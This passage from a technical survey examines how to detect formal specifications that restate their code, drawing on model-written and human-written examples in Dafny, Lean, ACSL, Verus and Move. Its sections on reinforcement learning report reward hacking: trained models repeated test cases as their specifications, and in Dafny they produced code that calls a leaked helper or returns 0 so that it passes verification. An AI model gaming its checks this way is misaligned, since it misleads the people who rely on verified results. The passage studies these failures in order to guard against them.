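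Human labels give the division some support. In a sample of 150 specifications, people labelled 48 misled and 27 weak, and the automatic method labelled 45 misled and 30 weak. Agreement on individual cases was moderate (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.51 and 0.57). The sample contains a much larger share of misled specifications than the full set, so the 32% that people labelled misled is not an estimate of how often models follow a bug.

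The misled count also leaves out specifications that follow the bug but that Frama-C could not prove. The criteria would generally put these among the 368 that the study calls wrong. This probably explains why only 2 of 424 valid specifications were misled for programs with nested loops, compared with 35 of 210 for programs without branches or loops. Frama-C could verify hardly anything with nested loops. Even for correct programs, it verified only 6 of 516 attempts when the model had both the requirement and the code.

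Wang, Chen and colleagues also tried to keep the code from influencing the model. The model first worked out the expected preconditions and postconditions from the requirement alone, and only then saw the code. This barely changed the number of requirement-consistent specifications, which rose from 676 to 680. Adding rounds of repair based on Frama-C's output and a model judge raised the number to 799, but misled and weak specifications did not consistently become rarer. GPT-5.5 did best after the first round of repair and then got worse.

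### Changing the code and keeping the requirement

This study comes closer to testing derivation than any textual signal does. A specification is derived from the code if different code would have led to a different specification. A tool given one specification and one program has to infer this from their resemblance. An experimenter can instead keep the requirement fixed, change the code and ask for the specification again. If the specification changes to match a new bug, the code is the likely source, even if the new specification is a set-based postcondition that shares no structure with the loop.

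A specification that repeats a mistake in the code may not have copied it, because the model may have misread the requirement in the same way as the programmer. A natural control is to have the model write a specification from the requirement alone and check whether the same mistake appears. The ACSL study included this control only for correct programs. Language models also give different answers to the same prompt, so an experiment needs repeated runs on unchanged code to measure how much specifications vary by chance. A wrong contest submission usually differs from a right one in many places, so a mutant with a single change would make it easier to trace that change into the specification.

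The same approach could detect copying from correct code, which behaviour tests cannot do. The experimenter would change the program's structure without changing its results, for example by running the counting loop from the end of the array to the beginning. If the model's ghost function reverses direction along with the loop, its shape came from the code, even though both versions of the specification are correct. The two programs for the maximum of a list would also be a suitable pair. Wang, Chen and colleagues varied only whether the program was right or wrong.

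These experiments require an author who can write the specification again without remembering the first attempt. A language model can easily do this, and the result is a rate for that model and prompt. For a specification already in a repository, a reader can use the rate to judge how suspicious to be, but not to determine whether that particular file restates its code.

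## Detectors applied to model-written specifications and code

Training runs and benchmarks produce more specifications than people can read, so researchers often check them with a *model judge*, a language model prompted to classify a specification or program against written rules. Researchers can give the judge the requirement in ordinary language, which the textual signals cannot take into account.

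### Three classes of specification

Wang and colleagues built such a judge into *AuXSpec*, the Lean project in which language models formalised 3,037 problems from LeetCode. The judge receives the problem description, the input constraints and the specification. It puts the specification in one of three classes:

- declarative, if its condition on the result is the one in the problem statement, and it ranges over the objects that the statement mentions
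- enumerative, if it applies that same condition to a list of candidates that it builds itself
- tautological, if it solves the problem, through a recurrence, table, greedy rule or simulation that the statement does not prescribe

One problem in the paper is to count the subsequences of a list that consist of one or more 0s, then one or more 1s, then one or more 2s. The specification defines the set of all choices of positions that select such a subsequence, and requires the result to be the size of that set. For [0, 1, 2, 2] there are three choices, since the 0 and the 1 can go with either 2 or with both. This specification is declarative, whereas an enumerative version would generate all 16 subsets of the four positions and keep the ones that qualify.

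A tautological version would contain the algorithm that the paper uses as its implementation. The algorithm reads the list once and keeps three counters: z for subsequences of 0s, o for 0s followed by 1s, and t for 0s followed by 1s and then 2s. A 0 changes z to 2z + 1, a 1 changes o to 2o + z, and a 2 changes t to 2t + o. On [0, 1, 2, 2], t ends at 3. A programmer who forgot that a new 2 can extend a subsequence already ending in 2 might write t + o and get 2. A specification with the same mistaken recurrence would accept that answer.

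The judge never receives the code, so it cannot detect copying. The models in this pipeline write the specification first, so there is no code to copy anyway. Of the three things that "restates" can mean, the judge tests only whether the specification introduces a procedure of its own. It is also unsuited to catching the error in the set-based counting postcondition, which is declarative but uses the wrong comparison, `<=`. A separate faithfulness judge checks for that kind of error, and it has to give a wrong answer that the specification accepts or a correct one that it rejects.

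### Procedures that the statement prescribes

The control-flow rule flags the specification for `fibfib`, but a judge with the problem description can let it pass because the description contains the recurrence. The words "does not prescribe" allow an exception for this and similar specifications.

During synthesis, Wang and colleagues add a broader exemption. A classifier labels in advance the problems that simply describe a transformation of the input, using a majority vote of three calls, and the tautology judge skips them. If each call were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Calls to one model about the same text tend to repeat the same mistake, though, so the real gain is probably smaller. If a model specifies an exempt problem with a different algorithm from the one in the statement, only the faithfulness judge can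 flag it.

Sums are a hard case for the rule. In the MaxSub task, the recursive helper `seqSum` is only one part of a declarative postcondition. If a task asked only for the sum of a sequence, the same helper would be the whole postcondition, and the task statement would not have prescribed a recurrence. A library function for sums would hide the recursion, so the verdict might depend on whether the specification uses the helper or the library function.

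The prompt for planning specifications includes a quick test for the same fault, in which the model covers the right-hand side of any equation for the result and checks whether a correct result is still recognisable. Taken literally, the test is too strict for counting problems. It correctly rejects the postcondition `c == CountLoop(a, t, |a|)`, but it also rejects `c == |set i | ...|`, even though another of the paper's prompts recommends specifying a count as the size of a set.

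### How often the judge objected

During dataset synthesis, the judge gave 3,143 verdicts and rejected 69 specifications (2.2%) across 61 problems. All of these specifications had compiled and passed their tests. The pipeline sent each rejected specification back for repair, and the judge eventually accepted one for all 61 problems. Its acceptance is weaker evidence of a successful repair than it may seem, because the same judge decides both times. Wang and colleagues report one problem where a judge, on a second reading, accepted a defect it had previously identified. In two other problems, a correct rejection led to a repair that introduced a new error.

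They also used the judge to train two models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, to write specifications by reinforcement learning. The judge received only attempts that had already compiled and passed their tests.

| Outcome of an attempt | 27B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Failed an earlier check | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Tautological | 7.7% | 8.5% |
| Not tautological, but rejected for another fault | 17.2% | 11.0% |
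| Enumerative, otherwise acceptable | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Full reward | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Number of attempts | 251,232 | 224,528 |

Of the attempts that reached the judge, about 15% of the larger model's and 21% of the smaller model's were tautological. Both rates are far above the 2.2% from synthesis, where stronger models wrote the specifications after a separate planning step. The difference probably has more to do with the models that wrote the specifications than with the judge. The table undercounts enumerative specifications, since an attempt rejected for another fault could also have been enumerative.

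### Turning a verdict into a reward

A tautological specification earned a reward of 0.1 in this training, while one that compiled but failed its tests earned 0.2 and a full success earned 1. The tautological specification earned less than the failing one, even though it passes its tests, because the training method samples 16 attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above their group's average.

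Suppose that none of the 16 attempts succeeds. Eight fail to compile and earn 0.1 each, four fail their tests and earn 0.2 each, and four are tautological. If a tautological specification earns 0.1, the group average is 0.125 and training discourages all four. If it earns 0.3, the average rises to only 0.175, so the model learns to write more of them. Wang and colleagues replayed their recorded attempts with both values and found that tautological specifications scored below average in every group when they earned 0.1, but above average in the groups without a full success when they earned 0.3.

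Enumerative specifications received 0.4 because they already state the right condition and need only a change of form. When the models tried to repair them, 74.1% of the larger model's repairs and 54.6% of the smaller model's produced a declarative specification that passed every check. The separate class was also needed in practice because judges limited to two verdicts handled these specifications poorly.

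The best evidence that the judges catch a real fault is a run in which Wang and colleagues trained the 9B model again without them, giving the top reward to every specification that passed its tests. Near the end of the run, 84.7% of the training attempts earned that reward, but only 20.0% of specifications for held-out problems met the full criteria, down from 35.8% fifty steps earlier. The model had learned to repeat the test cases in its prompt as if they were the specification, and tautological specifications rose from 1.9% of the evaluated samples at step 50 to 58.8% at step 150.

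Those percentages depend on the judges' own verdicts, but the results on the *VERINA* benchmark do not, because it scores a specification by comparing it with a reference on test cases. The following figures are success rates for a single attempt after a similar amount of training:

| 9B model | Test cases in the prompt | No test cases in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the judges | 71.7% | 67.3% |
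| Trained without the judges | 88.4% | 52.0% |

When there were no test cases to repeat, the model trained without judges lost 36 points and the model trained with them lost 4. The experiment removed all the judges at once, so the difference can't be attributed to the tautology judge alone. This was also a different kind of restatement, since the specifications repeated test cases rather than code.

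### A leaked helper in Dafny training

Tan's reinforcement learning study fixed the specifications and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write the code. It used 618 Dafny tasks for training and held out 265 for validation. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. An automatic check compared the contract in the output with the original and blocked commands that turn off verification. These rules still allow a method that calls a helper from its own postcondition and returns the result.

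The average reward on the held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Programs that compiled but did not verify received a reward of 0.1, so the share that verified at the end was between 53%, if all the other programs compiled, and 58%, if none did.

Tan then examined the outputs for five held-out tasks, which the training run had logged at every checkpoint. Measurements showed that the model was adding less and less text to each file and that its outputs were becoming more alike, both of which looked suspicious. Reading the files by hand revealed the farm-area solution, which only calls `RemainingFarmArea`, and the Cowbell Packing solution, which returns 0.

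The similarity measure compared each checkpoint's output, character by character, with the program that the model produced for the same task at the end of training, so it did not compare specifications with code. The score rises whenever a model settles on an answer, even a good one, and it reaches 1 at the final checkpoint by construction. Short output is also ambiguous, since a leaked helper, a weak postcondition and an easy task can all lead to a one-line program. The measurements gave Tan a reason to read the files, but they could not identify the leak without that reading. The call-graph rule, extended to shared helpers, would have been enough to detect this particular leak.

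Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the reward came from leaks. Tan addressed the leaks by filtering the data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every Dafny task in a larger benchmark from 0 to 3 on three scales: how faithful the specification is to the description, how much of the implementation it leaks, and how difficult the task is. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. It kept the smallest share, 196 of 677, from APPS, the collection that the original training tasks came from. It kept 294 of 443 from DafnyBench, a collection of existing Dafny programs.

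A task could be discarded for leakage, for being unfaithful or for being too easy, so the 1,185 discarded tasks are not a count of leaks. The threshold for leakage is also unclear. The printed rule lists faithfulness twice and omits leakage, presumably by mistake, and the only explanation in the thesis is that some leakage is tolerated.

On the filtered tasks, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The drop from 0.581 does not measure how much of the earlier reward came from leaks, because the new tasks came from more sources, the easiest tasks were gone, and the model had to answer in a different format.

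### Judges that examine the code

Gloeckle and colleagues use a model judge to enforce their rule that the code must be imperative. Their programs are in Velvet, an imperative language embedded in Lean whose methods can call any ordinary Lean function. A model can therefore write a purely functional solution, put `return` in front of it and present it as imperative code, as with the fold in verina_basic_57. The judge allows only constant-time built-in operations on the main path of the program, so the model has to write the loop itself. Invariants and ghost variables may still use functional definitions, since the proof has to connect the loop to those definitions.

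GPT-5 solved 142 of the 189 tasks in *VERINA* (75.1%) without the judge and 98 (51.9%) with it.

These results do not show that 44 solutions copied their specifications. The judge does not assess the specification, and it rejects a functional solution even when the specification does not reveal an implementation, as in verina_basic_33, an example printed by Gloeckle and colleagues. The 23-point difference is not an error rate for the judge or for GPT-5, because the rejected programs were correct and had proofs. The two figures also come from separate runs under different rules. With the judge in place, GPT-5 had to find loop invariants and prove them, and it may have failed some tasks for that reason alone. According to the paper, a manual review found the accepted programs properly imperative, but that review does not measure how many acceptable programs the judge rejects.

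This judge would be useless for detecting specifications that restate their code. It would pass the buggy `CountBelow` with `CountLoop` as its specification, because the code is a genuine loop.

*AuXSpec* uses a judge that receives both the specification and the code. Of 3,667 implementations that had passed all their tests, the judge rejected 717, 198 of them because the code repeated a computation from the executable postcondition, the version of the specification that Lean can run on test cases. Under the planning prompt, the model should call an existing definition from the specification unless it is too slow or has the wrong structure. The judge therefore objects to a copied helper but approves of a direct call to the original, whereas the call-graph rule flags the call and misses the copy.

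Sharing a helper is less harmful in *AuXSpec* than in the Dafny examples because proofs link each executable postcondition to a declarative one. The lemma that connected `CountLoop` to the size of a set served the same purpose.

### What is missing from the figures

None of these figures is a precision or a recall, because measuring either requires someone other than the judge to decide which specifications really have the fault. The same 69 rejections among 3,143 verdicts could come with very different values of both. If all 69 are correct and the judge missed no tautological specifications, precision and recall are both 100%. If only 35 are correct and the judge missed another 65 tautological specifications, precision is 51% and recall is 35%.

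People reviewed parts of *AuXSpec*, but they did not check whether specifications restate their code. One expert compared all 300 test problems with their descriptions, and two reviewers checked 100 specifications that the trained models had written and the judges had accepted. The reviewers asked whether each postcondition included every condition in the description, a test that a postcondition containing a correct algorithm passes.

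Agreement between two judges is not a substitute either, particularly when the fault is rare. Wang and colleagues had two DeepSeek models check the same 79 implementation plans for six faults, and the models agreed on 97% of the individual decisions. For one fault, a termination argument that relies on an artificial counter, one model flagged three plans and the other flagged five, with only one plan in common. They still agreed on 73 of the 79 plans, because neither had flagged 72 of them. For the same reason, a judge that approved every specification would have agreed with 97.8% of the tautology judge's verdicts.

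The number of tasks that remain after filtering is even less informative. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a system for repairing Verus proofs on several collections, including 67 tasks left after filtering a set of programs translated from Dafny. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system and both of its competitors each proved 64 of the 67 tasks (95.5%). Specifications that follow their code closely would make proofs easy, but so would simple programs, and neither the task count nor the success rate is enough to distinguish these explanations.

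The closest thing to a labelled set is the ACSL study's sample of 150 specifications, in which people marked the ones that followed a bug in the code. Because all the programs behind that sample were faulty, it contains no legitimate specifications that happen to resemble correct code, the kind that would produce false positives.

A first estimate of the tautology judge's accuracy would take little work. Labelling the 69 specifications it rejected would give its precision. Estimating recall also requires labelling a sample of the specifications it accepted, and the expert who reviewed the 300 test problems could have also checked whether each specification was tautological. If none of 300 accepted specifications turned out to be tautological, the true share could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would mean 31 missed cases among the 3,074 acceptances, so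 recall could be as low as 69% even if every rejection was right.

Labels for restating would also have to record whether the writer had access to the code. A researcher can control this by asking a model to write some specifications from the description alone and others from the code. Running a detector on both groups would show how much more often it flags the specifications whose writer could have copied the code.

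## How often specifications written by people trigger the signals

Many formal specifications written by people resemble their code for reasons other than copying, while others do restate it. Both kinds affect how much anyone can trust a flag.

### Requirements that are algorithms

MD5 computes a 128-bit checksum from a message of any length in a long series of fixed steps, and no simpler property identifies the correct checksum. *CLEVER* omits this task partly because a specification would have to describe the exact computation, and partly because the team found no popular Lean library of hash functions. The paper's method for writing non-computable specifications would still work, but the resulting relation would contain the same steps in the same order.

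If an author specified MD5 as a recursive function and implemented it as a loop, both matching rules would probably flag the specification, which would be a false positive. The specification and the code look alike because both follow the published standard, and a reviewer can compare the specification with that standard without reading the code. The author may still have written the specification from the code, but this matters less when anyone can look up the requirement.

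Another HumanEval task asks for the sum of two integers. The natural specification is `result = x + y`, which is also the code. *CLEVER* uses `result - x - y = 0` instead, to hide the implementation. This version shares only the names `x` and `y` with the code, so no signal fires, but it is equivalent to `result = x + y` and takes longer to read.

*HACL∗*, by Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues, describes a cryptographic library whose specifications transcribe published standards. They wrote the library in F\*, a language for verified programming, and compiled it to about 7,000 lines of C. One of its algorithms, Poly1305, computes a short tag that lets a recipient check that nobody has altered a message. Six lines of F\* completely specify the algorithm's arithmetic, which is modulo the prime 2¹³⁰ − 5. Addition, for example, is `(e1 + e2) % prime`.

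The code can't add numbers this large in one step, because the processor works with 64-bit integers. It splits each number into three parts, a₀, a₁ and a₂, of 44, 44 and 42 bits, which represent a₀ + 2⁴⁴a₁ + 2⁸⁸a₂. To add two numbers, it adds the matching parts and leaves the carries and the reduction modulo the prime for later. The proof has to show that no part outgrows its 64 bits and that the result, though not always equal to the specification's, agrees with it modulo the prime. None of the signals would flag this specification, because it shares little with the code except a plus sign.

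Zinzindohoué and colleagues note that proving correctness may be easy when code stays close to the standard, and becomes more interesting when the code is highly optimised. The signals would therefore flag some specifications in the same library and not others, even though all of them come from standards. A flag would mainly indicate that the programmer had not optimised the code much.

A transcription can also contain mistakes. The team kept the specifications short enough to compare with the standards by eye, and ran them on test vectors, which are published inputs with their correct outputs. The test vectors are independent of the specification and the code, so they would almost certainly expose a wrong constant that both shared.

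Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a similar arrangement in Lean. Researchers turn a standard into a Lean specification, use a tool called Aeneas to translate the Rust code into a model, and prove that the model matches the specification. The first releases cover the hash function SHA-3 and ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on keys that should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

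### Simple models of fast code

A slow, obvious program is sometimes the clearest description of what a fast one should compute. Dafny's function-by-method is designed for this situation. According to the Dafny manual, it suits implementations that use a loop, temporary mutable data or arbitrary choices that don't affect the result. As with `fibfib`, the control-flow rule wrongly flags the manual's Fibonacci example, but the copied-loop rule does not.

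In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues used the same idea on a much larger system, the Amazon Web Services engine that decides whether customers' policies allow a request. AWS services call this engine a billion times per second. Over four years, the team replaced the original Java engine with one they wrote in Dafny and compiled to Java.

The specification is a purely functional program. For essentially every function in it, the implementation has an imperative method whose postcondition requires it to return the same value as the function. For example, the top-level function returns an explicit denial if any policy denies the request, permission if some policy allows it, and an implicit denial otherwise. An imperative version would naturally have the same three branches, so a similarity measure could easily flag the specification.

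The team wrote this specification by reading the old Java code and its documentation. Deriving a specification from code is normally the fault the signals are meant to detect, but here the team was verifying a different program, the new engine. The new engine had to behave like the old one, so the old code's behaviour was the requirement.

Text pattern matching shows how much a proof against such a model can establish. In a pattern, `*` stands for any run of characters and `?` for any single character. When the specification reaches a star, it tries both dropping the star and keeping it while dropping the first character of the text. This is easy to understand but can take exponential time. The implementation uses a loop that takes at most quadratic time, and its 220 lines include 111 lines of ghost code.

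Suppose a programmer wrote a loop that matches each star with as few characters as possible and never backtracks. For the pattern `*ab` and the text `aab`, it would match the star with nothing and the first `a` with `a`, then fail because the next character is not `b`. The recursive function also tries matching the star with the first `a`, and finds a match. The loop would therefore fail verification. The control-flow rule might still flag the correct version, because that version and the recursive function both test for an empty pattern and for a star.

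The proof is also useful even where the specification and code look alike. Chakarov and colleagues proved 52 lemmas about the specification, including that a matching denial overrides any permission and that two stars in a row mean the same as one. The fast implementation returns the same values as the specification, so it has these properties too. The team could also optimise the code and prove again that it returned the same values. In tests on live requests, they saw no incorrect results caused by an optimisation.

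The proof could not show that the specification matched the old engine, so the team tested that separately. They first built an executable version of the specification in Scala and compared it with the old engine on generated policies and requests. They found and corrected 13 differences. Later they ran the new engine alongside the old one in production and compared the results.

The production comparison found seven more mismatches, all due to an inaccurate or incomplete specification. In one case the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to simplify the proofs, but the old engine used them. The new code had already passed verification, so it matched the specification, and both were wrong. The eighth version of the new engine finally matched the old one on 10¹⁵ production samples.

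### Tools that generate the resemblance

Some programmers use a tool to generate the specification from the code. Verus' *Automatically producing a spec function for executable code* documents an attribute, `dual_spec`, for small functions that only compute a value. The attribute removes the ghost variables and proof blocks from an executable function and generates a spec function with the same logic. In the guide's example, `f` adds two 32-bit integers, both below 100, and its contract is `returns f(x, y)`, where `f` refers to the generated spec function.

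This contract would still hold if the programmer had multiplied the numbers by mistake. The call-graph rule correctly flags it, because the specification comes from the code by construction. The contract does no harm as long as nobody treats it as a check on `f`. It exists so that other functions' contracts can refer to the value `f` computes, and those contracts can still be informative.

The `exec_spec!` macro works in the opposite direction. In the example from Verus' *Producing executable code from spec functions with the exec_spec! macro*, a spec function `on_line` states that every point in a sequence has equal coordinates. The macro generates an executable function, `exec_on_line`, with a postcondition that requires it to return the same answer as `on_line`, and a proof that it does.

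The macro's list of supported features includes recursion, sequences and quantifiers over a bounded range of indices, but not the size of a set. To generate code for the counting task, an author would therefore have to replace the set-based specification with something like `CountLoop`, which the signals are more likely to flag.

`dual_spec` copies a mistaken `<=` from executable counting code into the specification, and `exec_spec!` copies one from a spec function into the code. The proof still succeeds in both cases. With `exec_spec!`, however, the reviewer has to check a specification, which the author can write directly from the requirement.

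In these two cases a detector can determine the direction of copying from the source file, because the attribute or macro records it. It could flag every use of `dual_spec` as derived from code and not flag `exec_spec!`. That evidence is missing if the detector is given only the generated functions, or if a programmer writes both versions by hand.

### Specifications in the Diem Payment Network

Xu's *Not All Move Specifications Are Created Equal* examines the Diem Payment Network, a project in which people restated code on a large scale. Diem was a payment system that began at Meta. Its developers wrote it in Move, a language for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Many of the developers were experienced programmers but new to formal verification.

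Xu divides the specifications into three types:

- abstracting specifications, which record a requirement or an intention
- proof assistance, which helps the verifier to prove the abstracting specifications
- denotational specifications, which shadow the implementation and add no information

The study relies on selected examples and the project's commit history. Xu acknowledges that judging the usefulness of the examples is subjective, and plans user studies to support the conclusions.

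The project had 8,372 lines of specification and 11,813 lines of code. About 800 lines of the specification protected the most important safety properties, such as access control, and about 500 helped with proofs. Xu describes the rest as mostly pre- and postconditions of internal functions that merely shadow the implementation. By subtraction, these come to about 7,000 lines, or 84% of the specification.

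That percentage does not measure how often specifications restate their code, because Xu did not classify every line. Elsewhere, Xu accepts that contracts are useful when they cover public functions or deliberately fix how an internal function behaves. Xu says that counting the deliberate ones would require interviewing the developers. A count of lines also gives long specifications more weight than a count of specifications would.

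One of Xu's examples is a function, `run_foo`, that accepts a new value only if it is at most 100 and no smaller than the stored value. It then stores the new value. The specification has a clause for each step:

- the function aborts if the value is greater than 100
- the function aborts if the value is less than the stored value
- after a successful call, the stored value equals the new value

An outer function checks that the account exists and calls `run_foo`, and its specification repeats all three clauses.

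This is a plain restatement, but most of the signals miss it. Neither the code nor the specification contains a loop or recursion, and the specification doesn't call the code. A subtree comparison would find little beyond shared variables, constants and field names, because the specification negates the code's conditions. For example, the code requires `val <= 100`, and the specification lists `val > 100` as an abort condition.

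Xu prefers a version with two global invariants, which are conditions on the blockchain's stored data. One requires that the stored value never exceed 100, and the other that it never decrease. These invariants use the same comparisons as the code, without reversing them. Their advantage is that they also cover every other function that changes the data, including functions not yet written.

Xu also defends a specification that closely resembles its code. A function combines a category and a reason, each between 0 and 255, into one error code by shifting the reason left by eight bits and adding the category. One postcondition requires the result to equal `category + (reason * 256)`, which is the same formula with the shift written as a multiplication. The only condition visible to callers is a separate, abstract one, that different inputs give different codes. Xu considers the formula useful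 because the developers evidently meant to require this exact encoding, so flagging it would be a false positive.

These judgements also depend on how Move's verifier works. When one function calls another, the verifier by default uses the called function's body and ignores its specification, so a detailed contract on an internal function contributes nothing to the proofs of its callers. In Dafny, callers of a method rely only on its postconditions, so the same contract might be essential, and much of what Xu calls denotational in Move could count as proof assistance.

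The commit history suggests another possible signal, which is how often a specification changes with its code. Early in the project, the two changed almost in step, while the global invariants that came later remained fairly stable. A specification that changes with every edit to the code may well just describe the code. But a change in the requirement also forces both to change, and Xu does not report how often they changed together.

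Some developers defended specifications that closely match the code as a second, independent version of the program. If different people write the specification and the code from the same requirement, they are unlikely to make the same mistake, and any disagreement prompts a discussion. Xu accepts this benefit but does not regard it as assurance from formal methods. By the definition used here, a specification written independently does not restate the code, although its text may look the same as a copy's. Even a real copy has some value later, since it makes verification fail if someone accidentally changes the code's behaviour.

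### Textbook programs and public Dafny files

In *DafnyBench*, Loughridge, Sun and colleagues (2024) observed the same habit in Clover, a collection of small textbook programs that they describe as human-written. They noted that Clover's specifications sometimes directly repeat the algorithm. They printed two examples but did not count the others.

In one example, the method `Triple` computes `x*3` and its postcondition is `r==3*x`. By the measures defined earlier, the overlap is only 0.38 and the containment 0.50, because the factors are in a different order. Sorting the factors would raise these scores to 0.57 and 0.67. As with other short functions, the formula could have come directly from the requirement.

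The other example adds 3 to one element of an array and sets another to 516. Its postcondition describes both changes and also requires every other element to stay the same. No statement in the code corresponds to that requirement, so even a postcondition this close to the code would catch an accidental change to a third element.

In *Formal Verification Requires Writing The Same Code Twice?*, Tušil argues that oversimplified teaching examples give people the impression that verification means writing everything twice. One example converts a string to upper case. The code loops over the letters, and the specification quantifies over the same positions with the same call to `uppercase`. By contrast, a merge sort of about 30 lines in a Rocq library has two short correctness theorems, stating that the output is sorted and that it is a permutation of the input. If Tušil is right, collections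 of textbook exercises will contain more specifications that restate their code than larger projects do.

Loughridge and colleagues removed the assertions and loop invariants from 782 Dafny programs and reported how many still verified. A program that verifies without them shows one sign of a trivial proof.

| Source of the programs | Programs | Verified without assertions or invariants |
|---|---|---|
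| Public GitHub files | 556 | 113 (20%) |
| Clover | 62 | 23 (37%) |
| Dafny-Synthesis, translated by GPT-4 | 164 | 72 (44%) |

The GitHub figure is too low as an estimate for public files, because the researchers excluded files that contained no assertions or invariants. They started with 1,112 files that verified, of which 374 had no postconditions and 459 had no assertions or invariants. Removing both groups left 556, so 277 files were in both groups. The other 182 files without assertions or invariants did have postconditions. Adding the 113 in the table gives 295 of the 738 files with postconditions, or 40%.

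Nobody has checked how many of these 295 files restate their code. Many may contain programs without loops, and the researchers left any lemmas in place. The 40% is therefore the share that the signal would flag, and the signal's precision is unknown.

### How the share of restating specifications affects precision

Precision depends on how common restating is in a collection, as well as on the signal itself. Let p be the share of specifications that restate their code, r the recall, and f the share of legitimate specifications that the signal flags. Then:

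precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

The figures in the next table are invented. Each row describes 1,000 specifications and a signal with a recall of 90%.

| Restating specifications | Share of legitimate ones flagged | Correct flags | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 500 | 20% | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| 20 | 80% | 18 | 784 | 2% |

The first two rows use the same signal. One in three of its flags is correct in the first collection, where 10% of the specifications restate their code, compared with 82% when half do. To reach 82% in the first collection, the signal could flag only about 2% of the legitimate specifications instead of 20%.

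The last row describes a hypothetical library where nearly all the specifications come from published standards and the code follows them closely. Restating is rare there, and the signal fires much more often on legitimate specifications. A team that measured 82% precision on textbook exercises would learn very little about the signal's performance on such a library.

A tool could avoid some false positives by exempting code generated by `exec_spec!`, functions that implement a named standard, and models with proved lemmas that connect them to the requirement. If these made up half of the 180 false positives in the first row, exempting them would raise precision from 33% to 50%. But a specification that cites a standard can still copy a mistake from the code. If the exemptions also covered 10 of the 90 correct flags, precision would be 47% and recall would fall from 90% to 80%.
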